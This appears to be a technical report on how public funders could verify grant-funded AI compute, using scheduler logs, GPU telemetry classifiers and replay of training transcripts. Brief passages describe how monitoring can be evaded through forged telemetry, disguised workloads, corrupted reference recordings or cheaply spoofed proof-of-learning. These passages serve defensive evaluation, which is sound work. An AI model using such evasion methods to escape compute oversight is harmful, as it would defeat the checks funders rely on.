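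Discoverer may delete individual job records six months after a project expires, although it may keep the project's total usage for longer. Under Kolev's acceptable use policy, the final report on a standard allocation is typically due within six months of the allocation's end. A funder that waits for the report before asking about the jobs could find the records deleted. If the total remains, the funder could learn that the project used, say, 50,000 GPU-hours, but not whether it ran 200 small jobs or one large one.

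Operators tend to delete job scripts, which take up a lot of space, sooner than job records. *PurgeJobEnvAfter PurgeJobScriptAfter needed* (Senator, 2023) describes an operator who wanted to keep accounting history indefinitely but needed scripts for only two to four weeks, or up to eight for some projects. In reply to *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table* (Ole, 2025), Stephen Kendall of SchedMD suggested that operators who store scripts might want a shorter deletion period. A single setting then governed both scripts and job records, so a shorter period would have removed the job history too. Slurm version 26.05 has separate settings, which *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05* (Ole) discusses. Operators can now delete scripts sooner without losing the job history, but the scripts are what a verifier would most want to read.

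Operators also differ in what they may look at and whom they may tell. The University of Birmingham runs Baskerville, another British research machine, under an *Acceptable Use Policy and Conditions of Use*. In the United States, ACCESS's rules on logged information apply across many centres.

| Policy | How long the operator keeps job records | Inspection | Sharing with others |
|---|---|---|---|
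| Kolev, for Discoverer | At least six months after the project expires | No routine inspection of datasets; possible for legal, contractual or security reasons | All users of the cluster can see each project's usage |
| University of Bristol, for Isambard-AI | No period in the access terms | Users must supply information about their material on reasonable request | University may share details of projects and material with UKRI |
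| Baskerville | No period given | Operator may inspect information about use where lawful and necessary | Operator may tell funders about incidents |
| CEA, for TGCC | Period declared to the French data protection authority | Administrators have access to everything users store or send | No clause on funders; staff have duties of confidentiality |
| ACCESS | No period given | No clause on users' files | Disclosure to cooperating organisations, only as necessary |

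Discoverer's rules forbid users to store datasets unrelated to their project, but staff do not routinely look inside datasets, so they would normally need some other reason to suspect a breach. Isambard-AI's terms let the university ask a project what its data are in order to verify compliance, and users agree in advance to answer. The answer still comes from the user, but it gives the operator a specific statement to check.

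NAIRR has the least clear arrangements for reporting usage to the funder. ALCF's call for NAIRR proposals has no rule on what each provider must tell NSF about individual jobs. ACCESS allows operators to use logged information for monitoring and security and to share it with organisations that cooperate with the programme, so useful reporting is permitted but not required.

### From normal logs to a harmless model

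Suppose an official reads a project's log, finds nothing odd, and concludes that the project did not train a harmful model. The conclusion depends on at least five premises:

1. The records are complete, so every job that the project ran on the machine is in the log.
2. The records are authentic, so nobody has altered them.
3. Each job was what its label suggests.
4. The project did no relevant computing elsewhere.
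5. The purpose of the work was harmless.

Whether usage logs are complete depends mostly on good engineering. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* explains that Slurm queues new records if the database stops responding and sends them when it recovers. In a long outage the queue can fill up, and Slurm then starts to drop records. An operator can also set Slurm to enforce usage limits without storing any job information. On a well-run machine, the logs are usually complete. Discoverer's users, for example, can reach the compute nodes only through the scheduler, and the login nodes, where they prepare their work, have strict limits on processors and memory. Compute accounting, which checks that the recorded jobs add up to all the available chip-hours, would further test whether the logs are complete.

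Whether a funder can rely on the records depends on whom it distrusts. Ordinary users cannot change the entries for time and chips, though Slurm has tools for changing a few other fields after the job ends, including the comment and one of the exit codes. The operator's staff control the whole database. Senator's team had edited theirs directly, on SchedMD's advice, to stop it growing too large. This was innocent maintenance, but it shows that trusted people can change a Slurm database, as they can an ordinary business record. SchedMD recommends authenticating the messages sent to the database, which protects it against outsiders. A funder that doubts the operator would still need its own copies of the records, taken at regular intervals during the project.

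Job names are weak evidence of what a job does, because users choose them and can enter anything. A saved script is better evidence, but someone has to read and understand it, and a line that opens a data file does not show what the file contains. Chip readings can help show whether a job was training a model, but not what the model was learning.

A log also covers only the machine that produced it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies this as the main limitation of providers' records, which omit work done with other providers or on computers the organisation owns. Public operators could reduce the problem by pooling their logs, since Slurm can collect records from several clusters in one database if each username refers to the same person everywhere. The pooled logs would still omit work on private machines. The fine-tuning example in the previous section needed little more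 than three GPU-hours, so a group could run it overnight on a single GPU of its own.

The log contains no direct evidence of a project's purpose, so the funder relies on the project's own declaration and final report. Even a group with a harmless purpose could carelessly produce a dangerous model, so the official also needs to establish that the finished model lacks the capabilities the funder listed as dangerous. Testing the model can provide evidence of this, but the log cannot.

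### Three jobs with the same log

Three projects could each submit the job in the sample record. Each job would reserve eight GPUs for 59.3 hours, have the name "finetune_v2" and finish without an error.

| Project | What the job does | What the danger depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Flood forecasting | Adapts a weather model to predict river levels | Mainly whether people rely on a bad forecast |
| Software security | Adapts a language model to find flaws in computer code | Who can use the model, and how quickly developers fix the flaws |
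| Toxin design | Adapts a protein model to propose more potent toxins | Whether the funder approved the work and the group can contain the model |

In practice the three jobs would probably differ a little in memory use and disk traffic, but this would not help the official much, because a job that reads 400 GB of data is no more dangerous than one that reads 300 GB.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the problem precise:

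odds of harm after reading the log = odds before × P(log | harmful) / P(log | harmless)

The fraction compares how likely this log would be if the project were harmful with how likely it would be if the project were harmless. If harmful and harmless projects are equally likely to produce the log, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. An official who thought the project had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful should still think so after reading the log.

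A log helps an official judge whether work is harmful only when harmful work would tend to look different from harmless work, for instance because it needs far more computing than the project declared. For these three jobs, the official would learn much more from the project titles. A funder should therefore read the log alongside the declaration, and use the project's subject to decide which logs to examine more closely.

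### A ceiling on computing

Logs can prove that a project did not exceed a certain amount of computing on a machine. The calculation needs only the number of chips, the time and the highest speed the chips can reach:

total FLOP ≤ chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second

If the eight GPUs in the sample record were like those in Isambard-AI, running at their low-precision peak of about 3.9 × 10^15 operations a second, the ceiling would be

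8 × 213,480 × (3.9 × 10^15) ≈ 6.7 × 10^21 FLOP

At the more realistic rate from the previous section, the job would have performed about 6.8 × 10^20 FLOP, a tenth of the ceiling. The ceiling is better for ruling things out because it holds however efficient the program was. This job's ceiling is about one-fifteenth of the old American reporting threshold for biological models, 10^23 FLOP, so the job could not have reached that threshold.

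Schedulers limit how long a job may run, so a large training run often spans several jobs. The funder should therefore add up all the project's jobs before comparing the total with a threshold. The ceiling also covers only the computing the project added, not the computing used to train any model the group started from.

At Discoverer, the size of the award provides nearly the same ceiling as the log. *SLURM GPU billing* gives the example of a project with 5,000 GPU-hours, which Slurm counts as 300,000 GPU-minutes. Once the project has used them, it can run no more GPU jobs. Isambard's *Accounting* describes a softer limit. A new job starts only if the project has enough credit left to finish it, but the operator never stops a running job because the credit has run out. A project's balance can therefore fall below zero, which makes the logged total the safer figure at Isambard.

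Units can also cause mistakes. Isambard counts in node-hours, each worth four GPU-hours, so an award of 10,000 GPU-hours appears in the project's account as 2,500. It also measures a job's usage by whichever resource takes up the largest share of a node. A job that uses two of a node's four GPUs and all its CPUs is therefore recorded as using the whole node, and converting that record into FLOP would count twice the GPU time actually used. This error is at least on the safe side, because it makes the ceiling too high.

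Hafez's messages show how easily an honest reader can get the total wrong. One Slurm report listed 178 GPU-hours for a project over a few days in April 2025, but the job in the sample record alone came to 474. A colleague suggested that the second figure included the full running time of jobs that had started before the period. Correcting for this removed most, but not all, of the discrepancies. Paul Raines then reported that four monthly totals from his own cluster added up to about a fifth more than Slurm's total for the same four months. A funder should ask the operator how the total was produced before accusing anyone of exceeding an award.

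### Who held the account, and whether the scale fits

The log also shows which login submitted each job. Discoverer ties logins to people unusually durably, because the operator permanently reserves each username and its ID number for one person, even after that person loses access. The operator also registers every login key itself. TGCC accepts connections only from the network address the user declared when applying for the account, which makes a stolen password less useful.

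Usage logs don't prove who was using an account. The University of Bristol's contract makes users responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it. The funder can therefore identify who is responsible for a job even when it doesn't know who ran it. Isambard also shows the principal investigator how much compute each team member has used, which makes a stolen account easier to spot.

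Third, a log can establish a gap between the declared and actual scale of the work. If the log showed one enormous run instead of the 200 small ones in the sample NAIRR request, the total usage could match the award, but the work would not be what the reviewers approved. The number, length and size of the jobs are therefore worth checking separately from the total.

Discoverer builds part of this comparison into the scheduler on its older CPU cluster. Staff take the maximum number of processors and the maximum job length from the approved application and set them as limits on the project's account. A project that declared 512 processor cores can't use more at one time unless the investigator requests a change, which gives staff a reason to ask what has changed. Funders could apply the same method to GPUs at almost no cost.

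A gap of this kind, like any other departure from a declaration, should first be raised with the investigator. Large unused balances are also ambiguous. Discoverer may treat them as misuse if the project cannot justify them, but the usual explanation is probably that the student who was going to run the jobs has left.

### Who controls the log

Much of the literature on verifying AI training is about treaties that would let one country check another's data centres. The inspected country owns the chips, employs the staff and writes the logs. Its government may have something to hide, so the inspectors need evidence that remains reliable even if the operator tries to deceive them.

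*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the tools best suited to this task are the least developed. One is a tamper-resistant meter inside each chip that counts the chip's operations. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms fully, and that the mechanisms would take another four years to become widespread. It rates the metadata and billing records that cloud providers already collect as usable today.

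A public funder has an easier task than a treaty inspector because the operator normally cooperates with it. The users who might misuse the machine do not run the scheduler, and the people who do run it have little reason to conceal misuse. They can turn on script storage, keep records for longer, or call the investigator. The funder can therefore rely on ordinary logs that would be nearly worthless in a treaty inspection, though it still has to worry about dishonest users.

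Cloud credits take away part of this advantage. A cloud company's records cover the type and number of chips, the hours, the network traffic and the power used. If the customer runs its own scheduler on the rented servers, the company can show that the customer rented 64 GPUs for a month, but only the customer has a list of the individual jobs. The company also has a commercial interest in keeping customers' affairs private, even if it has no obvious wish to protect a dishonest customer. A funder should settle what records it will receive before it hands over the credits.

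The operator of a university-run machine may have to report on its own staff, as noted earlier for Isambard-AI. Under Baskerville's policy, the operator may share information about incidents with funders, which leaves the decision largely to the university. The conflict of interest is much smaller than when a government inspects itself, and it is no reason to assume bad faith. Still, it would be sensible for the funder to receive regular copies of the job records, so that what it knows does not depend on the university deciding that something is wrong.

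### Privacy and confidentiality

The main objection to closer monitoring is that the great majority of projects have legitimate secrets. Hospital patients never agreed to let a computing centre's staff browse their scans. A company may be working on an unpatented product, and an academic group may fear that a reviewer from a rival laboratory will learn about its unpublished method. Discoverer's decision not to inspect datasets routinely is reasonable for these projects.

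Even the basic log can reveal more than users expect. At Discoverer, everyone with access to the cluster can see each project's account name, allocation and consumption, so a firm could track how quickly a competitor is using its allocated hours. Slurm's default settings also make job records visible to all users. An operator can hide these records from other users and still supply them to the funder.

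Privacy is not much of an obstacle to measuring how much compute a project uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data or code, and issue a warning at set fractions of a regulatory threshold. A funder could adopt this directly, for example by asking for a warning when a biology project passes 35,000 GPU-hours, about half the amount needed to reach 10^23 FLOP at the realistic rate.

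Questions about content are harder, but the funder can sometimes answer them without seeing the data. At TGCC, system administrators already have access to everything that users store or transmit, and are bound by strict duties of confidentiality. Such an administrator could check whether a dataset matches the declaration and tell the funder only the result. For a specialised subject, the administrator would need help from a scientist bound by the same duties.

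Keeping records for longer also reduces privacy, since each job record shows what a named person was doing at a particular time. A funder could limit this by asking operators to keep individual job records until it has reviewed the final report, and to delete them after a fixed period unless an investigation is open. Scripts and datasets reveal much more than job records, so the funder should ask for them only when a project's subject or scale justifies it. It should tell applicants this before they accept the award, so that a hospital or company with data it cannot show to anyone can look for compute elsewhere.

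## Identifying training from chip readings and power draw

A scheduler's records show how long a job held its GPUs but not what the GPUs were doing. An operator can learn more from telemetry, which is readings of a chip's physical state during a job, such as its power draw, temperature and memory use. In 2026 several research groups used physical readings to distinguish training from other work. They made few errors, but they tested small numbers of chips. Their results are most useful to an inspector enforcing a ban on training. A public funder usually pays for training on purpose, so it needs the readings to distinguish harmful training from other training.

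### Why training leaves a trace

A training run repeats one short step many thousands of times. Each step runs a batch of data through the model (the forward pass), calculates how each parameter should change (the backward pass), and updates the parameters. Inference needs only forward passes.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that the weight update is the clearest sign of training. The chip probably spends most of the update moving numbers in and out of memory, so it draws less current than in the rest of the training step. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text uses about three times the energy of running it through the model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this extra arithmetic as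 a physical constraint, because a program that skipped it would no longer be updating the model.

When many GPUs train one model together, their power draw rises and falls in unison, because they all calculate at high power and then draw less while they exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a drop of about 30 per cent roughly once a second. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), which presents a new collection of GPU power recordings, reports that the swings in large training jobs are big enough that engineers have to manage them. The cycle is much fainter on a single chip. Kimpson and colleagues measured one Nvidia A100 drawing about 370 watts and found that the cycle changed its power draw by only a few watts.

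A chip can be busy without training a model. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 ways of running models without training them, and in 101 of these the chip did about as much arithmetic for each byte it moved as it does in training. A detector therefore has to use how the readings change over time as well as their level.

### Fitting a classifier

Workload classification means using such readings to infer what kind of computation a chip is doing. To build a classifier, researchers first run jobs whose type they know and record the readings. They cut the recordings into windows of a few seconds or minutes and reduce each window to a list of numbers, such as the average power, how much it varied, and whether it rose and fell at a regular interval. An algorithm then finds the combinations of numbers that best separate the known types. Most of the studies below use a random forest, which classifies each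 window by a vote among several hundred decision trees. The researchers then test the classifier on recordings they did not use to build it.

The method began with public computers rather than with treaties. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) describes work from 2015 to 2017 at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Applicants for computing time had to list the programs they expected to run, but staff had no easy way to check. In 2014, researchers had mined digital currency on a National Science Foundation supercomputer. Copos and Peisert put a single power sensor on a rack of 36 servers and tried to recognise standard scientific programs. With one program running at a time, they identified three of the ten programs without error, but recognised another in only 3 per cent of cases. Accuracy fell as they added the power draw of other programs to imitate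 a shared rack.

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published readings from individual chips, rather than racks, for 3,430 labelled training jobs on an academic cluster at MIT. Their best classifier used one minute of seven GPU readings to distinguish 26 neural network designs with 93 per cent accuracy. It generally did worse on the first minute of a job, perhaps because most jobs start by loading data. A funder can compare the network type identified this way with the declared type, but the same type can serve many purposes.

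### Built-in counters

Nvidia's GPUs report their power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and data traffic, and an operator can collect these readings without slowing the job. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of them once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to recent data-centre chips. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the rest included scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Collecting the data took only about 117 GPU-hours.

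They reduced each 30-second window to 166 numbers and fitted a random forest, which classified 98.2 per cent of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9 per cent of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others (its false-positive rate). They also left out each GPU model in turn, fitted the classifier to the other eight, and tested it on ordinary jobs on the missing one. Accuracy stayed above 99 per cent each time, so an operator might not have to refit the classifier whenever it buys a new GPU model.

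The counter readings reach the operator through software, so whoever controls that software could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari consider both a data-centre owner trying to deceive a regulator and a customer who rents GPU time. The owner could forge the readings unless special hardware protected them. The customer, much like a user of a public supercomputer, controls only their own programs, not the software that reports the readings. A funder that trusts the operator can therefore use the counters on today's chips.

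Collecting these readings on a busy machine is also practical. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) used readings taken every second for 31 days on a large academic AI cluster and matched to Slurm's job records. The researchers were looking for wasted electricity, but a verifier would also need to match readings to jobs. The matching is easier on that cluster because jobs there don't share GPUs.

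### Measuring the supply current

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, rather than using the chip's own counters, and recorded the current about ten million times a second. Their 930 ordinary recordings, each five seconds long, covered 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models excluded from its training data. Labelling every recording "training" would have been 55 per cent accurate. Most of the useful information was at low frequencies, and accuracy was still about 95 per cent at 38,000 readings a second, so a cheaper instrument might be enough.

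An auditor who owns the probe does not have to trust the operator's software. That is valuable in a treaty inspection, but a public funder would pay a lot to guard against an unlikely deception. Covering Isambard-AI would take 5,448 probes and physical access to every server. Fast electrical measurements can also reveal a model's design, as Gargiulo and Kulp note from earlier work on attacks, so the ordinary counters are a better choice for projects with commercial secrets.

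The 97 per cent figure also depends on what the researchers recorded. Their inference examples included only models reading text, not generating answers, although a real service does both.

### The signature check

A classifier of this kind needs examples of both permitted and prohibited work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes an alternative, the signature check, which needs only examples of permitted work. An inspector gets temporary access to the code, confirms what is running, and records readings from the chips while it runs. Later, the inspector compares new readings with the recorded ones and investigates anything that does not match.

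Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the idea with 23.4 hours of recordings, using one H200 and a small language model of 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. Kimpson fitted an algorithm only to recordings of this work, then used it to score how unusual each new five-second window was. The monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unusual.

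On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds of the first training step. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the false alarm occurred, so the monitor was tested on less than half an hour of real inference. It raised no false alarms during that inference, but so short a test is consistent with a true rate of up to about six false alarms an hour.

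An alarm in this system means that the work was undeclared, which may not be training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time that the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs. It also flagged a run that carried out training steps but discarded every update and so produced no new model.

Kimpson also applied two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published to the new recordings. One labelled every window of prompt-reading as training, while the other made this mistake in 2.4 per cent of windows. Gargiulo and Kulp had fitted them to different examples, and a user could not have told from either classifier which result to expect. An operator should therefore test any classifier on its own machine's ordinary work before relying on a published accuracy figure.

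Accuracy falls for some disguised workloads, to 43 per cent in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case. A corrupted reference recording can also cause the signature check to miss its targets. The operator's staff should therefore supervise the recording themselves and regularly test the monitor with jobs they know it should flag.

### Metering a whole building

Kimpson and colleagues used only simulated data to test whether training can be detected from the periodic pattern it produces in a data centre's total power draw. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of the windows without a large training run. The meter would need to take at least two readings a second. Research has moved quickly, since in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published false-positive rates for detecting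 training from power draw.

A building's power meter is of little use for checking a single project. In the simulation, one job accounted for 90 per cent of the computers' peak power, but a public machine may run hundreds of jobs for different projects, and the meter cannot show which job is training a model. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that non-AI programs with a regular cycle could trigger the detector, as would permitted training or fine-tuning.

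| Study | What it measured | Tested on | Main result | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in counters | Up to 8 GPUs in one server | 98.2% accuracy | Training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the supply cable | One GPU | 97% accuracy on unseen models | Training |
| Kimpson | Current in the supply cable | One GPU | 188 of 188 hidden episodes caught | Undeclared work |
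| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole building | Simulation | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | A regular cycle like that of training |

### Training is usually allowed

On a public AI machine, even a perfect detector of training would raise frequent alarms, nearly all of them about work the funder had approved. Detecting training is useful only for projects that aren't supposed to do any, such as one given computing time for climate simulation or for running an existing model over a large archive of documents. Training on such a project's account would give the operator a good reason to call the principal investigator.

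For most projects, it is more useful to check whether the work matches the declaration, and the results of Tang and colleagues suggest one way to do so. Their 26 designs included versions of U-Net, a network often used on medical scans, and of BERT, a language model. If a group had declared a U-Net and the readings looked like BERT, the operator would have grounds to ask why.

The signature check compares work with a declaration more directly, and it could suit a long run with fixed settings. One of the operator's staff could read the code and record the first day, and the monitor could compare the following weeks with that recording. But the recording might need to cover more than one day. When Kimpson used a few minutes from a single session as the reference in a rough check, 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days looked unusual.

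Exploratory research would be much harder to monitor, because a group may change its model, batch size or code several times a week. When Kimpson left prompt-reading out of the reference, the check flagged all prompt-reading as undeclared, even though the same model was running on the same chip. The sample NAIRR request described earlier listed about 200 planned runs across four tasks. Recording each variation in advance would take staff a lot of time, and skipping some would cause honest work to be flagged. Kimpson did not test how this work grows with the number of declared workloads.

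Even a perfect match in chip readings and power draw would not verify the training data. Repeating parts of a run from saved records can provide stronger evidence about the data, but it places a greater burden on the project.

### Harmful and harmless training

None of these studies tried to distinguish harmful training from harmless training. Physical readings are unlikely to do it well, since a chip does almost the same arithmetic whether a protein model is being trained on medicines or toxins. The readings might differ slightly if one set of sequences were longer, but length doesn't make a toxin dangerous.

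Scher and Thiergart list training GPT-2, an early language model, on different data as one example of an activity that an inspector might record. A simple experiment could train the same model with the same settings on two datasets and measure whether a classifier could tell the runs apart. A positive result would apply only to those two datasets. To recognise harmful training in general, the classifier would need a feature that harmful datasets share and harmless ones lack, and there is no obvious reason such a feature would appear in a power reading.

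### A base-rate example

Suppose that somebody nevertheless built a detector of harmful training runs, with the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured for training in general. A public machine runs 100,000 jobs, and ten of them break the rules. The detector would catch 98.9 per cent of the ten, which is almost certainly all of them or all but one. It would also flag 3.06 per cent of the 99,990 permitted jobs:

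0.0306 × 99,990 ≈ 3,060 false alarms

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs that break the rules | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Permitted jobs | 3,060 | 96,930 | 99,990 |
| All jobs | 3,070 | 96,930 | 100,000 |

Only about one alarm in 310 would be genuine. Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy, which Copos and Peisert mention as a common weakness of systems that search for unusual behaviour. If staff spent two hours on each alarm, the work would take more than 6,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for between three and four people. They would probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before they had checked them all.

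An alarm would multiply the odds of harm by 0.989 / 0.0306, or about 32, using the same form of Bayes' rule as for logs earlier. That would raise the odds from roughly one in 10,000 to only about one in 310. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to fall to roughly 0.01 per cent, about 1/300 of the measured rate.

Real machines can be busier than the one in the example. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites records of 880,000 jobs from six months at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The same false-positive rate would produce nearly 27,000 false alarms there, or about 150 a day. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025) reports that the MIT cluster's public data contain more than two million job records from about nine months.

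The example treats Rahman and Tajdari's error rates as rates for whole jobs, but they apply to 30-second windows. The 59.3-hour job from the previous section contains about 7,100 such windows, so at 3.06 per cent the detector would wrongly flag about 220 of them if the job were permitted. An operator would need a rule for combining windows, such as Kimpson and colleagues' three out of five. They combined their five-minute windows over a whole day and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

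Combining windows works well when errors are random, but it helps much less if a kind of permitted job resembles prohibited work from start to finish, because the same error then recurs in every window. Nobody has measured how common such jobs are on a large public machine, so the true number of false alarms could be far below 3,060 or somewhat above it.

A funder can raise the share of alarms that are genuine by choosing which jobs to examine. Suppose it applied the detector only to 1,000 jobs from projects on sensitive subjects, and these included five of the ten violations. It could expect about five genuine alarms and 30 false ones, which two people could check in a week. It would miss the other five violations, so this approach depends on how well the funder judged the projects before awarding them computing time.

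### Large shared machines

The best results so far come from small experiments. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in a single server, and the common workloads they list as untested include services with many simultaneous users and large data-processing jobs. They tested only Nvidia chips, not those of other makers, such as the AMD processors in LUMI. Gargiulo and Kulp used one GPU, as did Kimpson. A run across hundreds of servers should produce a stronger rhythm because the chips work in step, but these experiments did not test that.

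When jobs share a machine, telling them apart is less of a problem with readings from individual chips than with a building's meter, because the scheduler records which job held which GPU. Operators would still have to collect the readings reliably from thousands of chips and store them. The 31 days of readings from the academic cluster took up 162 gigabytes, which is small for a supercomputer.

A shortage of public data is slowing this work. *A Physics-Aware Framework for Short-Term GPU Power Forecasting of AI Data Centers* (2026) relied on MIT's readings from 2021, which its authors believed to be the only public dataset showing how AI work affects a data centre's power use. The readings came from a cluster of 448 GPUs of a type several generations old. *LLM-PowerTrace* adds newer recordings but also describes a lack of open data linking known jobs to detailed power readings.

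### A public archive of labelled readings

One proposal is for publicly funded clusters to fill this gap by publishing their telemetry, with each job labeled as training, inference or non-AI work. Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, would be a natural place to start. Swiss researchers used it to develop Apertus, an open language model whose parameters and training data are public, so publishing the chip readings as well would reveal few secrets. Public projects such as Apertus have enough chips and can release the labels, whereas large AI companies probably would not release theirs, and independent researchers, who can label their own jobs, have too few chips. Other countries' clusters could join later, and operators could add measurements of network traffic and supply current.

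This archive is modelled on Galmon, a volunteer network that tracks Europe's Galileo navigation satellites. Volunteers built it within about two months of a week-long failure of the satellites in 2019, when official information was scarce. The proposal's author points out that satellites broadcast their signals to everyone, whereas a GPU's readings stay inside the data centre unless the operator chooses to record and release them. An operator with something to hide could also forge its telemetry, whereas nobody was trying to fool the Galileo volunteers.

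The author also objects that a voluntary scheme would mostly attract organisations that nobody is worried about. A company could join to appear cooperative without accepting real verification, and governments might then decide that voluntary reporting was enough.

These objections matter more for an international treaty than for a public funder, which normally trusts the operator and can make participation a condition of paying for a machine. The larger problem for a funder is that an archive of ordinary public work would contain few harmful runs, perhaps none, so researchers could use it to measure how often a detector flags harmless projects but not how often it catches dangerous ones.

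The false-alarm rate would still be worth knowing, because it largely determines whether staff could handle the alarms. Operators would have to protect their users' privacy, as MIT did by removing or anonymising all identifying information before it published its data. An operator could also start without publishing anything, by running an existing classifier over a month of past jobs, comparing the results with the projects' declarations, and counting how many honest groups it would have had to call.

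## Checking a training run against its declaration

A verifier can learn more about a training run by repeating parts of it than by measuring the chips. Training again with the same starting parameters, code, settings and data, used in the same order, produces almost the same model. If a group says it trained a model on 40,000 chest scans, a verifier with the group's records can repeat a few stretches of the training and check whether the results match those the group recorded.

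The method began as a way to settle who owns a model. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed "proof of learning", in which developers show that they trained a model by producing records that only its trainer would have. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea for governments that want to check companies or each other. (Chinchilla was a large language model of 2022.)

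### The training transcript

Shavit's training transcript has three parts: the code and settings, including the seed that fixes the program's random choices; the data, in the order the program used them; and a series of checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved at intervals. Many programs also keep running averages that affect the size of the next adjustment to the parameters. The checkpoints must include these averages, or a repeat of the run would soon diverge from the original.

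The group also has to commit to its records so that it can't change them later. It does this with a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one number in the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A funder can therefore hold the hash of a dataset without seeing the data, and confirm later that the group has presented the same dataset.

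On a public machine, the check could follow the order used in *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for verifying training that a customer pays somebody else to do:

1. Before the run, the group deposits hashes of its code, settings, dataset and starting parameters.
2. During the run, the program saves checkpoints at fixed intervals and records which data it used between them.
3. After the run, the group deposits hashes of those records and of the finished model.
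4. The verifier then chooses some segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints.
5. For each segment, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps on the recorded data, and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

The two results will differ slightly, because chips do not always round numbers in the same way. The verifier accepts the segment if

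distance between repeated and saved parameters < ε

where ε is a small tolerance that depends on the rounding noise and the number of steps. Shorter segments allow a stricter tolerance, but the group then has to store more checkpoints.

The verifier also needs to check that the last checkpoint matches the model the group handed over. It should then check that the starting parameters are random numbers from a known seed or, for fine-tuning, those of an existing model that the group has named. Otherwise the transcript could leave out earlier training.

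A match is good evidence but not proof. *SciCheck* (2026), which adapts the method to scientific projects, notes that later researchers fooled the 2021 check for less than the cost of honest training. Shavit wanted a method that would work even against someone willing to spend more than the original run cost, but left finding one as an open problem. The group must commit to its transcript without knowing all the tests the verifier will use, which makes cheating harder. However, a group that uses reinforcement learning can't commit to all its data in advance, because the model generates much of that data by attempting tasks during training.

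Other researchers look for traces of the data in the checkpoints. A language model does unusually well on text it has just trained on, so a verifier can test whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data the transcript lists just before it. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe 2023 work of this kind by Choi and colleagues, but object that it rarely detects undeclared data. That is a serious weakness for a funder, which is more worried about undeclared data than about whether a group used everything it declared.

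### Storage and computing costs

Each checkpoint of a model with 8 billion parameters takes up roughly 112 gigabytes if the program stores 14 bytes per parameter, a typical figure once the running averages are included. A run of 20,000 GPU-hours on 64 GPUs lasts about 13 days, so hourly checkpoints would fill about 35 terabytes. The group would have to request that space in its application, because operators such as Discoverer fix storage quotas in advance.

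*SciCheck* reduces storage by combining the hashes of all the checkpoints from one epoch, a full pass through the dataset, into a single hash. The scientist then keeps only the segments that the verifier selects. This saves a lot of space for an image model trained for a hundred epochs. A large language model typically sees most of its text only once, so one epoch may be nearly the whole run, and the method would save much less.

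Liu and Sharma avoid most of the storage by checking the run as it happens. At every step, a program running alongside the training records a compact summary of the parameters, together with hashes of the data and the running averages. It signs each record, links it to the previous one, and repeats randomly chosen steps during the run. The verifier can later confirm whether or not a particular item was in the training data.

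They tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. For the largest, it increased training time by up to 19 per cent and memory use by up to 11 per cent. At that rate, a run of 20,000 GPU-hours would need up to 3,800 more. Shavit expected developers to accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent, so a funder would probably reserve step-by-step records for its most sensitive projects.

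### How many jobs to check

Suppose each job has a 2 per cent chance of a full check, and a check always finds a breach if there is one. If a project breaks the rules in 50 jobs, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

If the whole breach is in one job, the chance of detecting it is only 2 per cent. Choosing jobs with equal probability therefore works worst for a single very large run, which is the kind most likely to produce a powerful model.

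The remedy is to weight the checks by GPU-hours. Consider a project that uses 50,000 GPU-hours: 20,000 on one large run and 100 on each of 300 small jobs. The verifier picks ten GPU-hours at random from the usage log and repeats the segment that contains each one. The large run accounts for 40 per cent of the hours, so the chance that at least one pick falls in it is

1 − 0.6^10 ≈ 99.4%

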